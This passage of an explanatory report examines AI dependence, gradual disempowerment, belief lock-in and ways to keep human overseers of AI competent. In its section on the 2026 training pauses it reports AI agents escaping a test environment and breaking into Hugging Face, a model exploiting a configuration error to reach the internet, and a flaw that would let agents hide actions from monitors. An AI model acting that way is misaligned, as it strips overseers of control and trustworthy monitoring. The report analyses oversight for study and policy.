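Repairs spread more slowly when a model has open weights. Suppose the 20 benefits offices each run their own copy, and the developer publishes a corrected version. Ten offices install it after one month and the other ten after six. In the meantime, the old version flags another 18,900 honest people whom an immediate central repair would have spared. Some offices may never hear about the corrected version, because the developer may not know who downloaded the first one.

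An office with its own copy of the model would have avoided both the sycophantic update and a sudden withdrawal like Fable 5's. If it had staff who could modify and test the model, it could also adapt it to the new filing rules without waiting for the developer. But twenty offices that download the same model still share its errors until some of them change their copies.

Open weights also limit what an order like the one in June can achieve. Anthropic says that Kimi K2.7 could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, publishes their weights. A government can forbid people to use such a model, but no single company could switch off every copy.

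Many deployers lack the computers or staff to run a large model, so they pay a hosting company to run an open-weight one. The host can then apply a fix for all its customers at once. If the host goes offline or drops the model, a customer can take the same model to another host and keep most of its prompts and tests, provided the second host doesn't rent the same data centre.

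## Whether dependence could become irreversible across a society

A society may struggle to undo a change that any single organisation could undo on its own. A benefits office that uses an open-weight model can switch hosting companies, and one that gives up AI can hire caseworkers. But if every benefits office in the country tried to hire caseworkers in the same year, there might not be enough people who knew the work.

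### Costly, slow and impossible reversal

Suppose a country's benefits offices employed 20,000 caseworkers before automating and employ 2,000 now. Returning to manual decisions would be *costly* if the other 18,000 had found different jobs but would come back for higher pay. It would be *slow* if they had all retired and the country could train only 1,500 new caseworkers a year, because replacing them would take 12 years. It would be *impossible* if it required something nobody could supply any more.

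Lost skills alone will rarely make dependence irreversible, because people with enough time can relearn most tasks from written rules and old cases. Claims that dependence could become irreversible are therefore mostly about power. People might know what they want to change but have no way to change it.

Some permanent losses of skill hardly matter. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) suggest that a programmer who can no longer code as well without AI may have lost nothing important if she codes better with it than she ever did alone. They worry more about people who lose control over their decisions and values.

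### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it has become expensive and slow.

The world took almost a century to stop using leaded petrol in cars. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021. Doctors had warned about the lead from the start, but it stayed in use partly because companies profited from the additive and many engines needed it.

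Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem, and recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct quickly and cheaply. Hosted AI models partly meet this standard, because the provider can change them on its own servers. OpenAI took about a day to undo its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. But changing a model doesn't bring back the staff that customers have dismissed or the procedures they have forgotten.

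### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Governments also need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so a government that ruins its citizens damages itself. Soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

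If AI systems do people's work, governments and companies need people less. Competition also puts pressure on them to automate, since a company that insists on careful human review may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that holds back may fear falling behind its neighbours. Companies that grow rich from automation can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. By then, the institutions that might have reversed the trend are less responsive to the people who want it reversed.

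Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can't reliably afford necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Economic growth could look excellent in both cases, so the usual statistics might not reveal the problem.

| Premise | Existing evidence | What remains a forecast |
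|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need their work, taxes and consent | Historical research that links taxation and military service to political rights | That institutions would stop serving people once the need had gone |
| AI reduces this need | AI already does much of the work in some jobs, such as programming | That AI will replace people in almost all work |
| Competition penalises those who hold back | Companies and states often copy more productive rivals | That human oversight will cost too much for anyone to keep it |
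| Weakened institutions fail to correct the trend | Industries such as tobacco have used their wealth to delay regulation | That this will happen in most institutions at once, and permanently |

The best real-world comparison for the first premise is the *rentier state*, a government funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such governments depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Political scientists disagree about how strong the effect is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that rising oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil began to hinder democracy around 1980, after governments had taken over oil revenue that foreign companies used to control. Norway was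 a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one.

Oil states are also an imperfect comparison because they still need human officials and soldiers. Nobody has observed a state that could do without both, so there is no historical evidence of how one would behave.

The second premise is far from true of whole economies. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent of US economic output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. A lasting fall in labour's share would be one sign that their forecast was coming true, though it could have other causes. They propose separately measuring the share of output that AI produces.

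### Objections and replies

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would notice the trend and use one institution to repair another. If AI took most jobs, for example, governments could tax the profits and pay every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed to tax their wages.

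Their answer identifies a real danger but doesn't show that the remedy would fail. Retired people do little paid work and receive a lot of public money, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. But most younger voters expect to retire, so they have a reason to protect pensions. If almost everyone lived on payments from the state, recipients could not count on a separate group of workers to support them.

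Another objection is that new machines have usually made people better off, as workers moved to tasks the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may also take over the new tasks workers would move to. The disagreement is about whether there will always be enough work that people do better or more cheaply than AI, or that customers want a person to do. Past automation is weak evidence here because no earlier machine could do most kinds of mental work.

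Reliable personal AI systems might also protect people's influence. A citizen's own system could read a 900-page bill for her, warn her if it weakened her rights, and help her organise with others. Kulveit and colleagues include such systems among their possible remedies. But they argue that making each AI system obey its user wouldn't be enough, because companies can together push people out of decisions even if each company's system does exactly what the company asks. Disempowerment could therefore happen with obedient AI, though Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely it is.

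Governments could also weaken the competitive pressure by imposing the same rules on every company, as they do when they require clinical trials for new drugs. Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI would help only temporarily at best, because countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't. International agreements would reduce this problem. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they believe people can still intervene.

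### Beliefs that circulate between people and models

People can use their influence to correct a system only if they can tell that something is wrong. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI could weaken this ability by repeating people's own beliefs back to them. The paper uses *lock-in* to mean a state in which a belief becomes so dominant that alternatives almost disappear.

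In their mathematical model, many users estimate the same quantity. Each user collects her own evidence and tells the AI model what she believes. The AI model combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each user treats as independent evidence. But the result partly reflects her own earlier belief, so she counts the same evidence twice. She then reports her increased confidence to the AI model, which returns it to everyone.

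Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI model gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI model's. A weight of 0.1 means treating a belief as one tenth as certain as its holder claims. The group settles on a false belief if

*number of users* × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which old evidence is multiplied each time it travels from the users to the AI model and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25. One unit of evidence returns as 0.25 units, then about 0.06, and soon becomes negligible. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, and one unit returns as 4, 16 and then 64. New evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the growing old evidence outweighs it, and chance errors in the earliest observations decide what everyone believes. Each user would have reached the truth from her own evidence if she had ignored the AI model.

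With millions of users, even tiny weights would seem to pass the threshold for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Fact-checking also makes lock-in less likely, as does anything the AI model learns from sources other than its users.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 agents and an "authority", all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Each round, they consulted the authority, which they took for an expert although its only information was the agents' own beliefs. On all four topics, the agents converged on a position near one end of the opinion scale. In one case, opinions that were divided at first became almost uniform after 200 rounds.

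The simulation shows that the process can happen, but it is poor evidence that people behave this way. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts that could have changed their minds. Real people also argue with their friends and read the news.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were across about 838,000 conversations over a year, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If models learn from people who have learned from models, variety should fall over time, and it should fall faster when a newly trained version arrives.

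The results were mixed. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes with enough data. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

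A new version could also change what people write for reasons unrelated to this feedback loop, for instance because it is better at programming and attracts more programming questions. Restricting the analysis to moral and political ideas reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Variety can also fall because people learn the truth and agree more, so less variety doesn't necessarily mean more error. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments, which chatbot companies could run most easily.

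### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. New AI methods can appear suddenly, but developers then have to build useful products, and organisations have to change how they work to use them. US factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the way people worked in them.

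The delay should be longest where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier research, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models are harder to test, as Epic's sepsis model showed. Its training inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it had partly learned to predict sepsis from signs that a doctor had already found it.

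Narayanan and Kapoor also question figures that make adoption look fast. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

Taboga estimates that weekly AI use on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, grew about 109-fold between January 2025 and July 2026. That figure overstates how much people's work changed, because one programmer with an AI agent can use more tokens in an afternoon than an office uses in a month of asking questions. It also doesn't measure how many hospitals or courts rely on AI.

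The US military's use of Claude during the Iran war is a clearer exception to the slow adoption of AI in dangerous fields. Safety concerns slow adoption only if someone with authority acts on them, and a government in a hurry can ignore them. Legal limits can also arrive late, as when the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

Slow adoption helps only if people use the extra time. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic and Horizon on ordinary accounting software, and people noticed the faults in both early, yet correction took five years for Robodebt and 19 for Horizon. Organisations that adopt a technology slowly may also abandon it slowly, for the same reasons. A hospital that needs ten years to reorganise its wards around an AI system will probably not reverse the change in one year.

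### AI companies' dependence on their own models

Adoption has been fastest inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code added to the company's internal repositories in May 2026, compared with single digits before early 2025, according to Fudan University's summary of the report. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Employees of these companies would have to correct a faulty model, so a loss of understanding among them could affect every customer.

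Anthropic's engineers were also adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in the same period of 2024. For every 100 lines added then, 800 are added now, at least 640 of them written by Claude and at most 160 by people. People may therefore write as much code as before, but they also have Claude's code to review, which is more than six times the entire output of 2024. This is a rough guide to the burden, because AI may use more lines for the same job and some lines need little attention.

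Although AI writes a high share of Anthropic's code, the company's engineers may still be able to write it without Claude, only more slowly. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes his company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. If he is right, OpenAI would lose some speed without AI assistance but could still do research.

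People increasingly depend on AI to supervise AI. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI monitors its most advanced models with automated classifiers that check every token a model processes. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

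That last rule is sensible because it requires stopping when there is uncertainty. But staff can apply it only if an AI system raises the alarm, because no group of people could read that much text themselves. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, which is some evidence of whether people there are still in control. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then halted research in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

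| Company | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet | It checked each type of work before resuming, and many runs were still paused in mid-August |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | It resumed after two weeks but held back its largest planned run for longer |
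| Anthropic, August | Some higher-risk reinforcement learning and external cybersecurity tests | It described the stops as temporary |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | It postponed the work to January, or later if the safeguards aren't ready |

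*Pretraining* is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. *Reinforcement learning* comes later and rewards the model for good results. Anthropic describes its August measures in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the November delay did not follow an incident and that smaller research projects continue.

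The pauses show that people at these companies can still stop major work and accept the expense. OpenAI says its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays" to research. It also expects to need more pauses, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

OpenAI's September pause is the most informative, because staff also had to stop using the most advanced models in their own work. But 11 days is too short to show whether they could manage without AI for a year, and they may have used older models during the pause. Pausing the training of a new model also doesn't show whether engineers understand the code that existing models have written, which the companies would have to test separately.

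OpenAI also relied on AI to repair its defences. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether there is a harder one. Testing with agents may well find more flaws than people would alone, but if the agents all miss the same weakness, staff may miss it too.

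Outsiders could check little of this at the time. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume and announced it only on 23 October, three weeks later. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this. After the August pause, Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that some internet users suspected companies might cite safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. The public has no good way to check whether a company's stated reason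 for a pause is true.

The pauses are also relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' premise about competition, because two fierce rivals did hold back and neither has visibly suffered for it so far. OpenAI postponed one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. However, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of both companies say some unreleased models are harder to control than earlier ones. Neither company has announced a general halt.

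Both companies' leaders doubt that voluntary restraint will be enough. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a common limit to their models' capabilities until they can monitor those models better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation and says only a law can make all companies comply. He also promises that after training each model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve future models.

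The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this two-week wait far too short. He fears that AI models will soon improve their successors with little human involvement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations might then be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks, half the time the invented benefits office took to notice that its model was flagging honest people more often.

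## Rules and practices that keep human overseers competent

A two-week wait before using a new model helps only if the people examining the model can judge what they find. A caseworker with the power to override a draft decision needs the same ability. Laws on AI mostly require only that there be a human overseer, whereas nuclear and aviation regulators also require operators and pilots to practise.

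### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between providers and deployers. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

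The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities.

Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments also weakened a separate duty on "AI literacy". Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to support staff in learning about it.

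Gan and Gan point out that neither article specifies how overseers should stay competent or how to test them. A benefits office could appoint a caseworker who is competent in 2027 and never check whether she still is in 2032. A regulator might argue that "necessary" competence has to last, but would have no standard for measuring hers. Guidance could fill this gap. The Commission now has to issue guidelines on both articles, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guideline on Article 14.

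The provision on automation bias has other weaknesses. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that awareness is hard to enforce by law, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the benefits office, the provider can warn caseworkers about automation bias, but it can't lower the monthly target that leaves them no time to read files. A warning alone may change little, since training and instructions did not prevent the bias in earlier experiments.

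### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that the policies relied on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests they often can't do.

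He also argued that such policies can do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable. A government can defend an algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off each decision, then blame that official when something goes wrong. The official may have had little real power, like the Polish advisers whose authority to override the system for sorting job seekers was mostly formal.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after a democratic review had approved the justification. The benefits office, for example, might have to plant errors in a few hundred drafts and count how many its caseworkers caught. If they caught few, the office couldn't cite their review as a safeguard.

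Researchers have since looked for ways to make individual oversight more reliable. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) recommends designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, with measures such as periodic mandates and collective decisions. Sterz and colleagues set out conditions under which a single overseer can be effective, a possibility that Green's evidence does not rule out.

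Under Green's proposal, approval before adoption depends on the skill people have at that point. Caseworkers who pass a test in the first year may fail it in the fifth, so the agency would have to repeat it. Reviewers should also test how well officials decide without the algorithm, because an imperfect algorithm with weak oversight may still make fewer mistakes than overworked officials would without it.

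### Whether overrides improve decisions

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of how well people and AI work together, combining 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

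Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of these experiments predate today's leading language models and that many used simple classifiers. The results also varied widely, and chance explains only about 2 percent of that variation, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. Everett and colleagues found a similar result for language models in their newer trial, where doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone.

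These experiments measured joint performance, which shows only indirectly whether people override the right cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied overrides directly, using American judges' decisions on whether to release defendants before trial. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm. An agency that knew which of its staff override well could give them more freedom to do so.

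People may be more useful when the system has broken down. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a US child welfare hotline whose staff saw a computer's risk score for each call. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. What callers told them probably helped them notice the errors.

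An office could therefore be right to allow overrides even if they reduce its accuracy in most months. Suppose overrides lead the benefits office to make two fewer correct decisions in every 100 when the model works normally, and six more in every 100 when new rules have made the model unreliable. Overrides then increase the total number of correct decisions if the model is unreliable more than a quarter of the time. If the office required specific evidence for each override, and this cut the normal loss to half a decision in every 100 without reducing the gain, the model would only need to be unreliable in more than one month in thirteen.

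### Reactor operators and airline pilots

US regulators require two groups of people who work with automation to keep practising. Gan and Gan describe the main rules.

| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days |
| Regular test | An operating test every year | Proficiency checks under separate rules |
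| After too little practice | 40 hours of shift work under supervision | Supervised takeoffs and landings, one with a simulated engine failure |

Reactor operators must work at least 56 or 60 hours of shifts a quarter, roughly a ninth of a full-time job. The plant runs normally for most of that time, so the shifts alone would not prepare them for an accident. Every year they must also practise specified abnormal events, such as a loss of coolant, which they can do in a simulator. The annual test then shows whether they can still do the job.

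Pilots can meet their minimum of three takeoffs and three landings in 90 days with very little manual flying, because they can switch on the autopilot soon after takeoff and switch it off shortly before landing. A pilot who flies by hand for five minutes at each takeoff and landing needs only 30 minutes of manual flying to meet it. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and normal flights.

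The Inspector General's 2016 audit found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient in manual flight. The FAA had encouraged them to practise flying manually but was poorly placed to find out how often they did.

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could adapt the reactor rules for people who check AI. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without AI, take regular tests, and work under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The organisation would set that minimum according to how many errors reviewers must be able to catch, because hours of practice don't guarantee skill. This would be harder to enforce than the nuclear rules. A country may have far more people approving AI output than the few thousand who hold reactor licences, and most of these reviewers have no licence that could be revoked.

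### Scheduled work without AI

Suppose caseworkers at the benefits office decide a tenth of its 1,520 flagged claims each month without seeing the model's draft. At ten minutes and $4 each, those 152 claims take 25 hours and cost about $600. But if the model gets 95 decisions in 100 right and a caseworker gets 85, about 15 more claimants would receive a wrong decision each month.

The office can avoid most of this harm by showing the caseworker the draft after she has recorded her own decision and before anyone acts on it. She still gets the practice, and when her decision differs from the model's draft, a colleague can look into the claim and the office learns which was wrong. The office should record her accuracy as well as how many claims she handles, or it will repeat the FAA's mistake.

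Nobody appears to have tested such a quota for people who review AI decisions. The Polish colonoscopy centres came close to an unplanned test, because their doctors still worked without AI on some days. If AI caused the fall in their unaided detection, those days were not enough to prevent it. But the cause is disputed, and Margondai and colleagues add that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find.

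Overseers can practise without handling live cases. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Staff in the benefits office could practise on old claims with known answers, where a mistake would harm no claimant. However, old claims might not include the new kinds that cause the model to fail.

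Requiring a minimum level of skill could become more expensive as AI improves. In Gan and Gan's simulation, requiring staff to always be able to catch half of all errors unaided adds nothing to an organisation's costs with the two weaker AI checkers, but adds about 15 percent with the best one.

Rotating staff is another way to keep them in practice. If each of twelve caseworkers spent one month a year on a team that decides claims by hand, one of them would always be working without the model. Hearing appeals would be especially good practice, because caseworkers would learn which decisions were wrong and why. Handovers would take time, and people new to the team would work more slowly. Rotation is an established response to the risks of automation, but there seems to be no trial of whether it keeps AI reviewers competent, and one month in twelve may be too little.

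### Seeded errors

The most direct test of a reviewer is to plant errors in her work and see whether she finds them. The tester must also count false alarms, because someone who rejected every draft would catch every error. A standard measure from signal detection theory combines the two:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound cases rejected)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 95 percent becomes 1.645. A caseworker who catches 50 percent of errors and rejects 5 percent of sound drafts scores 1.645. Her colleague catches 70 percent of errors but rejects 20 percent of sound drafts, and scores 1.37. The colleague catches more errors because she is quicker to reject any draft, but she is worse at telling faulty drafts from sound ones.

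The same cases can reveal automation bias. If the reviewers and the model provide independent evidence and the reviewers use both fully, the square of their joint score should equal the sum of the squares of their separate scores. Caseworkers who score 1.645 alone, with a model that scores 2.5 alone, should score about 3 together. A lower joint score suggests that they defer to the model too much, or that they and the model rely on the same evidence. If the office regularly scores the model alone on recent claims, it may also find that the model has become worse.

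Good tests take a lot of time. Reviewing 100 faulty and 100 sound drafts at ten minutes each would take a caseworker 33 hours and cost the office $800 in wages. The standard error would still be about 0.25, too large to tell the two caseworkers above apart with any confidence. Adding 300 sound drafts would reduce it to 0.16 but take another 50 hours. The office could spread the cases over a year, or combine the whole team's results if it only needs to know how well the team performs.

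Airports have used seeded errors for many years. Threat Image Projection software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then shows the screener whether she found them. Researchers have also planted errors in experiments with doctors who use AI, but few organisations seem to do this routinely with people who review AI decisions.

Reviewers may do better in a test than in their normal work because errors are more common in tests. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. The benefits office would get a more realistic result by planting occasional errors in everyday work. This might also keep caseworkers attentive, but someone would have to remove every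 planted error before it affected a claimant.

### Comprehension audits

Seeded errors are less useful for research at AI companies, where perhaps nobody has a complete list of right answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether staff understand the work they have approved.

An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a change to the way the company trains its models, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, these people would have to explain the design, how the code behaves, why they made their main decisions, and what they found. They could use AI to locate and display material but not to answer questions. For each important question, at least one of them would have to know the answer. They wouldn't have to explain a neural network's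 behaviour beyond what the field already understands.

The auditor would then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company would have to halt any release that depended on the work until its staff understood the work. After repeated failures, the responsible team would lose its authority to release anything.

A small sample could reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one project in twenty would fail, the chance drops to 58 percent.

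Nobody has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 of them would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. They admit that a pilot with no failures would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that staff understand their work or that the questions were too easy. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access auditors would need, but neither has promised to let them test what staff understand.

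Bodkin and colleagues also measured human code review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level for code that showed signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other code. Reviewers may still be working as hard as before. A typical regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code, and the same number of comments on that much code would have lowered the rate to about 35 percent of its earlier level.

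### Deciding what not to automate

An organisation can also preserve a skill by leaving some of the work to people. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) describes a protocol from the bank Santander's AI lab for deciding when to do this. A job stays with people unless automating it is expected to bring a net benefit of at least 15 percent. The protocol then scores four risks from 0 to 1: losing knowledge that is hard to write down, becoming less able to recover from failures, breaking present or future rules on human oversight, and losing people's trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them prevents full automation.

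The first of these scores is

*knowledge risk* = 0.4 × (1 − *codifiability*) + 0.3 × *irreversibility* + 0.3 × *criticality*

Codifiability is the share of the job's judgement that someone could write down as rules. Irreversibility reflects how long a replacement would need to learn the job, and criticality how much damage a mistake would do. The paper applies the protocol to four invented jobs:

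| Job | Deciding score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | All risks low | Automate |
| Sorting incident reports | Recovery from failure, 0.82 | Keep people |
| Coaching managers | Trust, 0.83 | AI assists, a person decides |
| Senior review of system designs | Knowledge, 0.80 | Keep people |

The protocol requires only a 40-field form for each job, but nobody knows whether its recommendations are good. Staff at the lab chose the weights by consensus, and a study comparing the protocol with past automation decisions has no results yet. Two analysts might also fill in the form differently for the same job. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that a company could adjust the settings to justify a decision it had already made to save money.

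A job that passes the check now may also fail it later. In one of the paper's examples, a job that requires five years' experience has a knowledge risk of 0.56, which passes. The protocol assumes that this risk grows by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases, so it would reach 0.71 after five years and fail. The paper recommends automating now and reassessing when the score is due to cross the limit, but by then the people with the knowledge may have left.

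The protocol also warns when AI does at least 80 percent of the work in a process, measured by time, unless regulation requires a human at one or more steps. Green's objection applies to this exception, because a legal requirement doesn't ensure that the person can tell whether the AI is wrong.

### AI that helps people oversee AI

Organisations could give overseers AI tools that make up for lost skills instead of trying to preserve them all. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

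The people in that study contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms, which still takes some skill, though how much depends on the task. If an AI assistant points out that a payslip contradicts a draft, almost any caseworker can compare the two documents. But if it reports a subtle flaw in how a company trains its models, an engineer may need nearly as much expertise to confirm the flaw as to find it. If the assistant reports nothing, a person who relies on it has no reason to look further, even though the assistant may have missed the same errors as the first model.

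Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone has shown that AI review is adequate. This is a reasonable demand for systems that could cause great harm, but nobody has shown that human review is adequate either. Anthropic's engineers now add so much code that people could hardly read all of it carefully. At that volume, a company that refuses AI help with review will probably have to leave much of the code unreviewed or write less.

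Deliberately planted errors could help determine how much human skill such a company needs. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage its research, for example by interfering with an experiment, and tests whether its oversight detects this. The proposal focuses on automated oversight, but the company could run the exercise with and without its AI monitors to find out what its staff would catch alone.

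A company could then use AI to review most of its work while keeping a smaller group of experts in practice. They would investigate a random sample of the work the AI had approved, and take over if the AI failed. How many experts an organisation needs depends partly on how long its decisions can wait. A benefits office might keep paying claimants during a failure and check their claims later, so a few practised caseworkers could be enough. An emergency department can't postpone its decisions, so every shift needs doctors who can work without the AI.

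## Rules and practices that keep organisations able to switch, stop or repair

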